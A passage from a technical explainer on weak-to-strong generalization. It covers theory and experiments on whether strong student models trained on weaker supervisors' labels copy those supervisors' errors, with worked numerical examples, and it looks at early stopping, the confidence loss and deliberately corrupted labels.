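The student drops the part it can't detect, so it learns $2u + z$ from supervisor 1 and $-2u + z$ from supervisor 2. The truth is either $\tfrac12 u + v$ or its opposite, $-\tfrac12 u - v$. To get each error, we subtract the truth from the score and add up the squared coefficients of the difference. In the first case, supervisor 1's score differs from the truth by $\tfrac32 u + z$, so its error is $2.25 + 1 = 3.25$. Its student's score differs by $\tfrac32 u + z - v$, so the student's error is 4.25.

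| Mean squared error | Truth is $\tfrac12 u + v$ | Truth is $-\tfrac12 u - v$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The inputs, the supervisors' scores and the students' scores are the same in both worlds. Only the correct labels differ, and unlabeled data does not include them. Yet supervisor 1 produces the better student in one world, and supervisor 2 does in the other. Whether training a student is worthwhile also changes. Supervisor 1's student is 1 point worse than supervisor 1 in the first world and 3 points better in the second.

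Averaging the two supervisors is a reasonable hedge. The student then learns only $z$ and has an error of 2.25 in both worlds, which is lower than that of any single supervisor or student in the table. The best mixture gives five-eighths of the weight to the better supervisor and has an error of 2. Without correct labels, no method can guarantee getting closer to that optimum, on average, than the equal mixture does.

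If the student is known to be able to represent the truth, its improvement over its supervisor equals the misfit, which anyone can measure without correct labels. But we still can't tell which supervisor produces the better student. In the two worlds where the truth is $\tfrac12 u$ and $-\tfrac12 u$, both students improve on their supervisors by exactly 1 point, yet a different student is better in each world. Knowing the supervisors' accuracy may not help either. Li and Cai give another example in which both supervisors have an error of 5 in both worlds, while one student's error is about 4.8 and the other's is 7.5. Which supervisor has the better student again depends on a part of the truth that can't be determined from the unlabeled data.

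A few correct labels can resolve this. In the table's example, the two candidate truths always have opposite signs, so one accurate label would be enough. In general, Li and Cai found that the number of correct labels needed to choose well grows with the number of supervisors rather than with the size of the student.

The examples prove that a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student can diverge, but they were constructed to show this. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they were more structured. These results don't show how far accuracy and value diverge for real supervisors.

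### From linear students to finetuned language models

Most of these results concern a student that learns a linear combination of fixed features, but finetuning a whole language model also changes the features. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, training on weak labels made correct answers easier to read from the student's activations, so training had changed what the student could represent. It may also make some of the supervisor's errors easier to represent. Li and Cai's formulas also require the student to respond linearly to its labels, so they don't apply to ordinary finetuning, and all their experiments use synthetic data.

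Squared error can also give a misleading impression of how many answers are wrong. In the earlier example, the supervisor scores answers by both correctness and length. If the student's score is $q + 0.9u$ and a positive score counts as "correct", the student judges every answer correctly, because length never outweighs correctness. If the score is $q + 1.1u$, length outweighs correctness whenever the two conflict, and the student is wrong on half of the answers. The inherited error rises only from 0.81 to 1.21, while accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

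*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the misfit result to classification, but requires a different training method. Ordinary cross-entropy weights the student's mistakes by the supervisor's probabilities. The new method minimizes a related measure that uses the student's own probabilities as weights, and it trains a mixture of many small classifiers, for example 100, on top of a frozen network. With these changes, the student again improves by at least roughly its misfit. The theorem does not cover naive finetuning.

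Some theory covers students that learn their own features. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied a two-layer nonlinear image network that learned from a linear one. When data were plentiful, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but they observed that training for too long could then make the student worse. This resembles the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw in reward modeling, though a two-layer network is much simpler than a language model.

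### Why imitation should win in the end

These theories all rely on something that stops the student from fitting its supervisor's errors. But a stronger student may have the features needed to fit them, and more training may teach a student to use features it already has. The student will therefore probably still end up copying its supervisor perfectly, as Burns and colleagues expect with unlimited data.

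Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyzed this limit for a student that is an infinitely wide network with random fixed features and unlimited data. After training for time $t$, it has absorbed a fraction

$$1 - e^{-kt}$$

of the supervisor's score along each feature, where $k$ is the speed at which the student learns that feature. Suppose, in the scoring example with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, that the student can detect the hash after all, but learns it a thousand times more slowly than correctness and length. If $k$ is 1 for those two and 0.001 for the hash, then at $t = 10$ the student has absorbed nearly all of the correctness and length parts and only 1% of the hash part. Its error is about 1. By $t = 5{,}000$ it has absorbed 99% of the hash part too, and its error has climbed to 4.95, almost the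 same as the supervisor's.

The student in this model beats its supervisor only if training stops early. Even stopping at the best moment has a limit. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor with an error of 0.1 could at best produce a student with an error of 0.01. (Oliveira and Paquette proved this for a mathematical approximation to the network, which closely matched their simulations.)

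Imitation saliency can be understood concretely as how quickly the student learns an error compared with the truth. Stopping early filters out errors only if they depend on features the student learns more slowly than the truth. In this example, the student learns the length error as quickly as correctness, so no stopping time gives it correctness without the error. The concern is that many of human supervisors' errors may be like this. We can't tell from the theory whether they are, because the learning speeds depend on the student's features.

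*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) provides evidence from language models. In distillation, a student learns to predict another model's next-word probabilities instead of the text itself. A student larger than its teacher outperformed it only when the amount of training text was limited. As the training text increased from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the student's performance eventually fell to the teacher's level. These students had not been pretrained on ordinary text, unlike those in most weak-to-strong experiments, so a finetuned student could start to copy its teacher at a very different amount of data.

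Before that limit, more labels do not always lead to more copying. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied linear students trained until they fitted every label exactly. A student with the same features as its supervisor could beat it if the number of labels fell within a certain range. With too few labels, the student failed to learn the task, and with too many, it inherited the supervisor's noise. But when the student had more features than its supervisor and labels were plentiful relative to those features, more labels helped.

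### What a student needs in order to copy

Even if a strong model can represent every hypothesis its weak supervisor can, it doesn't quite follow that with enough labels it will find the one that matches the supervisor. The limit argument is commonly made this way, and a simple example with a coin shows the problem with it.

Suppose the weak model considers just two hypotheses, that the coin always lands heads and that it always lands tails, and thinks each equally likely. It then predicts 50% heads for any single flip. Sampling labels from this prediction one flip at a time produces a mixed sequence such as heads, tails, tails, heads. Even a strong model that contains both hypotheses and many others can't reproduce this pattern if it has no hypothesis for a fair coin, because neither "always heads" nor "always tails" fits the sequence.

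The result depends on how the labels are made. If the supervisor chose one of its hypotheses at the start and kept to it, every flip would come out the same, and the strong model could easily copy it. With separate flips, the strong model needs a hypothesis about the supervisor's overall behavior, including how it weighs its beliefs against each other. Similarly, an emulator that lets a modern computer run games made for an old console usually needs considerably more computing power than the console had, because it has to reproduce how the console works as well as the game.

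A student might therefore have to be much stronger than its supervisor before it can imitate the supervisor's errors, which is some reason to expect weak-to-strong generalization to work when the gap in ability is moderate. This is less reassuring when the supervisors are human, because a model pretrained on human writing may already have something like the hypothesis that the strong model lacks in the coin example.

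### Limiting the supervisor's total influence

If unlimited labels lead to imitation, one response is to limit how much the model learns from them. A Bayesian learner could treat each label as a hint that raises the odds of that answer by some factor, rather than as an observed fact, as it ordinarily would. A factor of 2, for example, would move an answer from odds of 2 to 1 (67%) to 4 to 1 (80%). The factor could be larger for the labels most likely to be correct.

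Giving every label the same small weight only delays the problem, because enough labels will still push the student toward imitation. The proposal is therefore to shrink the weights as labels accumulate, so that their total stays below a fixed bound. For example, if the first label can change the odds between two hypotheses by at most a factor of 2, and each later label has half the weight of the one before, then all the labels together can change the odds by at most a factor of 4, however many there are. If the student's initial odds were 1,000 to 1 in favor of the truth over copying, they would stay at least 250 to 1. Stopping training early has a similar but cruder effect.

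The same bound also limits what the student can learn about the task. Suppose again that the supervisor is right 70% of the time and its errors are perfectly predictable. Each full-weight label then raises the natural-log odds of copying over the truth by 0.61, but raises the log odds of the truth over coin-flip labels by only about 0.08. A student that initially gives equal odds to the truth and coin flips needs the equivalent of 56 full labels to make the truth 100 times more likely. By then, the odds of copying over the truth have grown by a factor of about $7 \times 10^{14}$. A pretrained student that already favors the truth over coin flips would need less evidence, so a tighter bound would be enough. But if it can also easily predict its supervisor's errors, there may be no bound loose enough for it to learn the task and tight enough to prevent it from copying.

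## Small models as supervisors

The most detailed measurements of how closely students copy their supervisors are still those that Burns and colleagues made in 2023. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, the largest student in that study, but later work has mostly reported how accurate students were, without checking whether they copied their supervisors' mistakes.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

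The clearest signs of copying came from reward modeling. Students much larger than their supervisors often rose and then fell in accuracy during their first pass through the data. When student and supervisor were close in size, accuracy usually rose throughout.

The student had learned something general about what its supervisor would say, which made it less accurate even on the new comparisons used in the test. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model memorizes particular training examples. A student that sees each comparison only once has little chance to do that.

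Finding the best moment to stop takes correct labels. Someone without them could instead stop when the student best matches the supervisor on held-out questions. On the language tasks, where students went through the data up to twice, this gained only about 5 of the roughly 15 points of PGR that perfect timing would have added. As a student learns its supervisor's errors it matches the supervisor better, so this check gives no warning. (All these gains are probably slightly too high, since the best of many noisy test scores is partly luck.)

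### Counting the errors a student repeats

Student-supervisor agreement shows copying more directly. Suppose a supervisor gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, its student gets 78 right, and the two give the same answer to 82. On each of the 18 questions where they differ, exactly one of them is right. The student must be right on 13 of these and the supervisor on 5, since the student's score is 8 higher. So the student has corrected 13 of its supervisor's 30 errors, repeated the other 17, and added 5 of its own. In general, with everything expressed as a share of the questions,

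$$\text{shared errors} = \frac{1 + \text{agreement} - \text{supervisor's accuracy} - \text{student's accuracy}}{2}$$

Agreement is therefore higher than the supervisor's accuracy exactly when the supervisor also makes more than half of the student's errors. It is lower than the student's accuracy exactly when the student repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's errors.

Burns and colleagues found that after naive finetuning, students agreed closely with their supervisors at every model size and on all three kinds of task. The rate of agreement was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When this happened on tasks with two possible answers, most of the student's errors were ones the supervisor also made.

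The confidence loss lowered agreement significantly, mostly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a handful of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the true answers more often than with its supervisor, so it repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. Students trained with the confidence loss also lost less by training too long. Stopping at the best moment, instead of when the student best matched the weak labels, gained them only about 5 points of PGR, compared with 10 or 15 points under naive finetuning (the researchers report both figures).

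Adding random noise to the weak labels made them harder for students to copy, especially early in training, but the students ended up no more accurate. Standard ways of restraining a network, such as penalizing large weights or limiting changes to each layer, brought no significant improvement either. Unlike these methods, the confidence loss pushes the student toward its own answer.

### Larger students repeated fewer errors

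Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their supervisors less, despite their greater capacity, on language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modeling. On the language tasks, the trend was especially strong on questions the supervisor got wrong. It also held when the researchers looked at the students' probabilities instead of only their top answers.

This is less surprising than it sounds. On a yes-or-no question that the supervisor gets wrong, disagreeing with the supervisor is the same thing as being right. Larger models are more accurate, so they would disagree with a small model's errors more often even if weak labels influenced them just as much. To separate the two effects, one would compare each student with a copy trained on correct labels. In this invented example, both students face the same 100 questions, all of which the supervisor got wrong:

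| Questions answered wrongly | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---:|---:|
| After training on weak labels | 60 | 45 |
| After training on correct labels | 40 | 15 |
| Difference | 20 | 30 |

The larger student repeats fewer errors (45 against 60), but the weak labels harmed it more. Burns and colleagues plotted only the kind of number in the first row, so their agreement curves can't rule this out.

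PGR measures each student against its own ceiling. On the language tasks, it rose with student size, so larger students recovered a greater share of their possible improvement. On chess, both PGR and agreement fell with student size. A chess position offers many wrong moves, so a student that stops copying its supervisor's bad move may choose a different bad one. After learning from a much weaker supervisor, some large students played worse than the same models without finetuning. In reward modeling, agreement also fell with size, but PGR stayed low. Only the language tasks combined less copying with clearly better generalization in larger students.

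### Why larger students might copy less

If pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, as Burns and colleagues suggested, they may lack the features needed to predict those errors. This could explain why copying was incomplete, but it doesn't easily explain a trend with model size, since larger models generally represent more features. The supervisors and students also shared a general architecture and a pretraining dataset, so a student probably had at least some of the features needed to predict its supervisor's errors.

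A student may fail to copy its supervisor perfectly even when it could, because ordinary training may not find the perfect copy. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) studied distillation, in which one network learns to match another's predictions. The student had the same design as its teacher, an image classifier, so a perfect copy was possible. After training on the original images plus many artificial ones, the student still gave the same answer as its teacher on fewer than 80% of test images. In a simpler version of the experiment, training for far longer hardly helped, with agreement on the training images rising from 79% after 300 passes through the data to 83% after 5,000. Agreement jumped to nearly 100% when the researchers started the student's weights partway toward the teacher's.

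The same experiments show weak-to-strong generalization on a small scale. With little data, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As the dataset grew, agreement rose and the student's accuracy fell toward the teacher's. Stanton and colleagues also tested students that had learned from a different teacher, and these often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did. Much of what looks like copying may therefore be two networks independently reaching the same answer. The difficulty of optimization doesn't explain the trend with size, because giving students more capacity changed agreement very little. Unlike pretrained language models, these students had not learned from a large body of text beforehand.

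Limited data and short training are more promising explanations. The falling accuracy curves show that large students were still picking up their supervisors' errors when training ended, so agreement was measured before this process had finished. Longer training might have shrunk the difference between large and small students, or reversed it. It is hard to say how much longer, because more data does not always have the same effect. Oh and colleagues found this even with toy image networks. With 75 labels from a linear supervisor, their student memorized the labels and did no better than the supervisor. With 2,000 labels, it also fitted its training labels but did better than the supervisor on new images. With 20,000, it became nearly perfect before the decline already described.

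The truth may also be easier for larger students to learn. Burns and colleagues prompted models on seven of the language tasks, giving either no examples or five correctly labeled ones. Most models did poorly, but the largest, given five examples, did about as well on many of the tasks as models finetuned on correct labels. A model that needs only five examples to find the right answers can find them long before it learns its supervisor's pattern of errors. EleutherAI's Bayesian account predicts this. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows mathematically, in a simple nonlinear model, that a student can learn a task's easy features from its teacher and rely on its own pretraining for hard ones the teacher cannot capture.

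Of these explanations, an easily learned truth combined with short training fits the evidence best, because it accounts for both the good results of large students on language tasks and the later fall in accuracy. This protection against copying the supervisor's errors is fragile, because it depends on the student being close to the right answer before training starts. Pretraining leakage probably helped with that on the language tasks.

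### Whether unfamiliar errors are hard to copy

Whether students are slow to pick up errors they never make themselves depends on the training loss. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to end a list one item too early in about a fifth of their outputs, a mistake that the smaller student models almost never made themselves. The students wrote their own answers, and the teacher's probabilities supplied the training signal for every token.

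With the reverse KL loss, training pushes the student toward a token in proportion to the probability the student already gives it. After 42 training steps, the students' error rate had risen by less than 0.05 percentage points, compared with 13 to 23 points with forward KL, which does not scale the push this way. Qwen3 students that already made the mistake in as few as 0.11% of their outputs adopted it under reverse KL too, and some that had never made it adopted it after longer training.

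Naive finetuning acts like training with forward KL, because its cross-entropy loss has the same gradient. When Li and colleagues finetuned students on teacher-written text, the students also ended early, at nearly the teachers' rate. So under the loss used in most weak-to-strong experiments, never having made an error does little to stop a student from learning it. But this error was extremely simple, and the teachers were larger than the students. A small model's mistakes on science questions may still be difficult to learn, because nothing obvious in the question predicts them.

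The experiment also shows that measuring agreement with one answer per question could miss copied mistakes. On Qwen3 models, the inherited mistake appeared only when the researchers sampled outputs at random, not in the single most likely output. This is less of a concern for the trend in the 2023 experiments, because that trend also held for probabilities.

### Newer model pairs

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 size comparison on a newer family of models. EleutherAI's replication comes closest in design. It used Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Meta's Llama 3 8B as the student. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore does not require both models to share a developer and pretraining data. The replication scored models by how reliably they ranked a correct item above an incorrect one, rather than by accuracy. Its standard setup included the confidence loss.

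The researchers tried several ways of reducing overfitting. They had the trained student relabel the training questions, then trained a fresh copy of it on the new labels, and did this for two rounds. If the first student was more accurate than its supervisor on those questions, the second could copy its labels perfectly without harm. Relabeling did not consistently improve results. They also removed the labels that differed most from the predictions of a simple classifier applied to the student's activations, which gave worse results than leaving the data alone. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training might already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks.

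If so, there was little harmful copying left to prevent. But the replication did not report how often the strong model agreed with the supervisor's errors, so it cannot show this directly. It also tested only one pair of models, which cannot establish a trend with size, and only language tasks, where the original results were best. Preference data have remained difficult for newer models. Wen and colleagues reached their PGR of 0.23 by hand on such data.

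Small supervisors have also produced weak results in mathematics. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 3 70B on the 8B version's answers to school word problems and recovered just 7% of the gap. A DeepSeek pair of similar sizes recovered 51%. They blamed overfitting to wrong answers. When they had the supervisor answer each question ten times and kept only the questions it answered consistently, the Llama pair recovered 99%.

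Removing wrong answers raised the student's accuracy from 75.2% to 80.3%. This gain looks large as a share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling because the gap was only about 5.6 points. The improvement doesn't show that the student had been imitating the wrong answers, since removing them would also help a student that treated them as random noise. With a second stage of training, the share of the gap recovered (PGR) passed 120%. That is only possible because the "ceiling", a student trained on reference answers, was not the best the model could do.

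### When supervisor and student make different mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether one could predict the benefit of weak labels from how the two models answer before the student trains on them. Counting matching answers would not do, because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), subtracts the agreement one would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

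$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

A value of 0 means the models' errors overlap as much as chance would produce, and a negative value means they overlap less. For example, two models might be right on 70% and 78% of yes-or-no questions and agree on 82%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.70 × 0.78 = 54.6% of questions and both wrong on 0.30 × 0.22 = 6.6%, so they would agree on 61.2%. CAPA is (0.82 − 0.612) / (1 − 0.612), or about 0.54. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer. On multiple-choice questions, it also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

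The researchers paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained every pair on 15 of the 2023 language tasks. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation arises because gain is measured from the student's own starting accuracy, and a student that starts out poor both differs from its supervisor and has plenty of room to improve. After the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, the correlation shrank to −0.35, which was still statistically significant but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. Li and Cai cite the result as evidence that the best supervisor is not always the most accurate one.

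Goel and colleagues also compared each student with a second version trained on correct labels, a comparison missing from the 2023 agreement curves. They looked at the questions that this second version got right and the supervisor got wrong. Students trained on weak labels answered 72% of these questions correctly and gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28%, even though they had trained with the confidence loss. Some of those errors would have happened anyway, since two training runs never produce identical models. Still, 28% is a better estimate of copying than raw agreement, because it excludes questions that were too hard for the student even with correct labels.

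Following the supervisor also sometimes helped. Where the supervisor was right and the copy trained on correct labels was wrong, the students answered correctly 42% of the time. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the copies trained on correct labels 86.3%, for a PGR of about 0.46. A student that was right wherever either its supervisor or the copy was right would have scored 89.2%, so a training method that suppressed all influence from the supervisor would lose knowledge as well as errors.

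### What this implies for small models as stand-ins

If students gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own, a small model could be an unusually favorable supervisor. Whether a person would be less favorable depends partly on imitation saliency, which depends on whether the student can predict its supervisor's answers, including ones it would never give itself. CAPA does not measure this, because it compares the answers two models give. For example, a strong model might answer every question about popular myths correctly and still know exactly which myths people believe. Because its errors would be so different from a person's, CAPA would be low and might suggest a large gain, even though the model could very easily copy the person's labels.

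These two properties are more likely to occur together when the supervisor is a small model, because a large model has had little chance to learn about mistakes it does not make. Goel and colleagues did not vary them separately. Their finding therefore supports choosing supervisors by the kind of errors they make, but we can't extend it to human supervisors without testing how well the student predicts human answers.

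The mistakes small models make also change as the models improve. Goel and colleagues examined 130 language models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency. It also found that on one benchmark, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has disclosed any link between the two models.

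Newer results also show that language models make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

A capable recent model used as supervisor may therefore give the student errors that the student is already inclined to make, which could shrink the gains. A supervisor at the level of GPT-2 gives it less familiar errors and probably makes the results look better. But these studies mostly compare models of about the same ability, so they don't show whether a frontier model's mistakes are becoming more or less similar to those of a model with half a billion parameters.

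Pretraining data have also changed, because text written by language models is now common online. This weakens the assumption that strong models have no particular reason to know how small ones err. The closest experiment is *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), which found that learning from a weaker model's predictions during pretraining can improve a student. It measured task performance but did not test whether the student later copied a small supervisor's mistakes more readily.

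No published study seems to compare students that differ only in whether their pretraining data included model-written text. Such text might make less difference than its volume suggests, because most of it presumably comes from chatbots far larger than the supervisors in these experiments. Training on a chatbot's essays would teach a student little about which science questions a half-billion-parameter classifier gets wrong.

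## Labels made wrong on purpose

Replacing one small supervisor with another usually changes both the number and the kind of errors the student sees. By corrupting correct labels according to a rule, a researcher can change the kind of error while keeping the number fixed. Burns and colleagues ran three such experiments, reported in an appendix, to see what happens when a student can easily imitate its supervisor.

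### A student that contains its supervisor

One way to guarantee that a student can copy its supervisor is to give the supervisor only some of the student's inputs. Burns and colleagues ran a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on the science questions in SciQ and recorded its activations, which gave a long list of numbers, or features, for each question. The supervisor was a linear probe that used only the first $k$ features. The student was a linear probe that used those and more, so it could match the supervisor exactly by putting the same weights on the first $k$ features and zero on the rest.

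Each supervisor trained on 10,000 questions with correct labels and then gave yes-or-no labels to another 13,000. Students trained on those labels were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors on far more test questions than the supervisors got right, so they had learned many of the supervisors' errors. Agreement was below 100%, probably because the data were limited and the training included a mild penalty on large weights.

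For comparison, the researchers randomly flipped enough of the correct labels to match each supervisor's accuracy. The students then became much more accurate than their labels. Nothing in a question predicted which labels were wrong, so with enough data the errors averaged out.

The researchers also combined the two kinds of error by labeling the questions with a 300-feature probe and then flipping some of its labels at random. Students that saw every feature ended up about as accurate as the probe had been before the flips. They had filtered out the random errors and inherited the probe's own, as the squared-error theory predicts.

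With this mixture, the performance gap recovered (PGR) can look respectable even if the student copies all of the probe's own errors. Suppose the 300-feature probe is right on 75% of questions and we flip a random fifth of its labels. The share of correct labels falls to 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%. If the student reaches 75% and the ceiling is 85%, the PGR is 0.5. But the student may have just reproduced the probe's original labels, and measured against those its PGR is 0. Human labels also contain careless slips, so a student could beat its human supervisors by avoiding their slips while copying all their misconceptions.

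The experiment isolates the ability to copy, but it also makes copying easier than it would normally be. A finetuned language model starts with a tendency toward certain answers, and in EleutherAI's Bayesian account this prior is what favors the truth. A new probe has the features that pretraining produced but no initial preference among them. The supervisor's labels also follow a linear rule exactly, whereas the correct answers to science questions presumably don't, so the student could fit the supervisor better than it could ever fit the truth. The result therefore fairly represents a student with no initial tendency toward the truth, but it is probably too pessimistic about a pretrained model that can already do the task well.

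### Six kinds of error at one error rate

Burns and colleagues next made six sets of labels for each of several language datasets, all six with the same error rate. One set came from a small model in the usual way. For the other five, they started with correct labels and flipped as many as the small model had got wrong.

| Label set | Which labels are wrong | What would predict the errors |
|---|---|---|
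| Small model | Those the model gets wrong | The small model's habits |
| Random | A random selection | Nothing |
| Longest prompts | Those on the longest inputs | Length |
| Shortest prompts | Those on the shortest inputs | Length |
| Ceiling unsure | Those where the strong ceiling is least confident | How hard the input is for a strong model |
| Ceiling confidently right | Those where it is most confident and correct | How easy the input is for a strong model |

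PGR varied enormously between the sets even though they were all equally accurate, as Li and Cai's theory would allow.

Agreement also changed differently during training depending on the labels. The student often generalized at first from the small model's labels, then began to fit their errors. It began to fit the errors much sooner when they were on the longest prompts. With random flips, it often kept improving until the end of training, because it learned what the correct labels had in common without learning the flips. These patterns are expected if imitation saliency depends on how quickly a student learns the errors compared with the truth.

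Another reason the length rules are easy to copy is that a paraphrase of a long prompt is usually long too, so it also has a wrong label. In the terms of Lang and colleagues, the mislabeled prompts have few correctly labeled neighbors that could correct them, whereas a prompt with a randomly flipped label has mostly correctly labeled neighbors.

Long prompts may differ from short ones in difficulty or subject, so a low PGR with one rule could come from damage to a particular kind of question. Using both the longest and the shortest prompts partly guards against this. A student can detect length equally well in both cases, and if both rules give a low PGR, damage to one kind of question is a less likely explanation.

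Errors on the inputs a strong model finds easiest can do harm without any imitation. Imagine a student with a single feature, a score $s$ that is positive when the true answer is yes and negative when it is no. The scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a larger $|s|$ means a clearer case. The student learns one weight $w$ and answers yes when $ws$ is positive. Whether $w$ comes out positive depends on the average of $s$ times the label, with yes coded as +1 and no as −1. If every label is right, this average is 0.80. Making 30% of the labels wrong gives:

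| Wrong labels | Average of $s$ times label | Student's accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| A random 30% | 0.32 | 100% |
| The 30% with the smallest $\lvert s\rvert$ | 0.68 | 100% |
| The 30% with the largest $\lvert s\rvert$ | −0.13 | 0% |

In the last row, the clearest cases outweigh all the others, and the student learns to answer every question wrong even though 70% of its labels are right. It agrees with only 30% of the labels, so it hasn't imitated its supervisor; a student that copied the labels perfectly would score 70%. This is an extreme case, because real networks have far more than one weight.

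Some human errors might resemble this set. A strong model can classify a popular myth as false with high confidence, while people who believe the myth will mislabel it. Other human errors will fall on questions that are hard for everyone, and these are closer to the set where the ceiling has low confidence.

Errors of that second kind are also risky because they may coincide with mistakes the student would make anyway. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that improve themselves, therefore compares the rate of label errors on questions the model already gets wrong with the rate on questions it gets right. Label errors concentrated on the questions it gets wrong reinforce its mistakes, even when the overall error rate is the same.

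*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a result that fits this account. A model learned to work with numbers of up to 10 digits, then trained on its own answers for longer ones over eight rounds. In the next round, training on the model's own labels left it worse than training on labels with a similar number of random errors, given the same amount of data and training. The errors were the model's own, so the result is little evidence of how fast a student learns a supervisor's unfamiliar errors.

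The longest-prompts rule is a strange stand-in for a person, partly because length is a trivial feature and partly because the rule flips the label of every long prompt. A supervisor that follows it approves wrong answers to long prompts and rejects right ones, whereas someone who is too impressed by long answers approves them whether they are right or wrong. A student can copy that person by approving long answers, but to copy the rule it must work out the correct label and then reverse it whenever the prompt is long. The rule might therefore be harder to copy than the human bias it superficially resembles.

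### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

Burns and colleagues' most extreme experiment made copying the supervisor trivial. They ended every prompt with "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same text with "incorrect", depending on the small model's label, so the student could read the label instead of having to predict it.

| Average PGR | Original tasks | Weak label in the prompt |
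|---|---:|---:|
| Naive finetuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, the original figures would correspond to students at about 64% and 76%. With the label in the prompt, both students would stay within one percentage point of the supervisor.

The confidence loss probably failed because it strengthens whatever the student currently answers. For example, a question's true answer might be yes and its weak label no. Once the student has learned to copy the label from the prompt, it might give yes a probability of only 0.1. The loss rounds that to 0, so the blended label is 0 whatever the value of $\alpha$, and both terms push toward the supervisor's error. The researchers introduced the confidence term gradually, but a student needs very few examples to learn that one word in the prompt always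 matches the label, so it had probably learned to copy before the term had much weight.

Results varied widely around the average of 0.046, and on several tasks the confidence loss still brought real generalization. Perhaps the student was so sure of its own answers on those tasks that it had not fully switched to copying when the confidence term took effect, though the average PGRs aren't enough to confirm this.

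The student in this experiment copies its supervisor by reading a verdict it is given, and without that verdict at test time it would have nothing to copy. Imitating human raters is very different, because the student has to work out from the question itself what they would say, and it may get this wrong. A deployed model would usually not see its supervisors' verdicts, so to copy them it would have to predict them from what it had learned about the supervisors.

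The added sentence may also have had its own effect, since it sounds like a user's opinion. Canavan and colleagues measured a similar effect without faulty labels. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school math problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added a cue to one solution chosen at random. The cue was a character who agreed with the solution, extra punctuation, or a change of tense. The character's agreement lowered the accuracy of most elicitation methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy with the extra punctuation and within 2 points with the change of tense.

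No label had rewarded these methods for following the character, so an opinion in the prompt can influence a model's answers even when it carries no information. Canavan and colleagues suggest that this happens because the opinion is the most salient of the three cues. They found the same kind of failure with a cue that was already in the data. When the prompt asked whether public statements by politicians and others were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. These methods were prompting techniques and linear probes, and the researchers did not test finetuning or weak-to-strong training. Still, the near-total copying in the earlier experiment could have happened partly because the cue was a stated opinion.

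### What this means for methods tuned on small models

On the original tasks, the confidence loss recovered about 0.6 more of the gap than naive finetuning. With the label in the prompt, its average advantage was about 0.04. The method and the supervisor's answers were the same in both cases, and the only change was how easily the student could predict those answers. A research team that compared methods using only small supervisors would choose the confidence loss by a wide margin, but would learn almost nothing about how well it resists errors that a student can easily copy.

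The method could still be useful with human supervisors. Their errors are surely harder to predict than a word in the prompt, and Burns and colleagues concluded from the appendix as a whole that the confidence loss can help even when errors are easy to imitate. Human labels could fall anywhere between the two columns of the table, but a developer who reports a PGR of 0.8 from small-model labels has tested the favorable end of that range.

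Running the same method on an easily copied corruption would add a useful test with little extra work, but a method could pass by fixing only that corruption. If the label is in the prompt, the method could teach the student to ignore that sentence, which would not prevent errors that the student infers from the question. A method that removes the longest inputs from the training data would work only against a length rule. Using several unrelated rules, and keeping some hidden until the method is final, would make such narrow solutions less likely.

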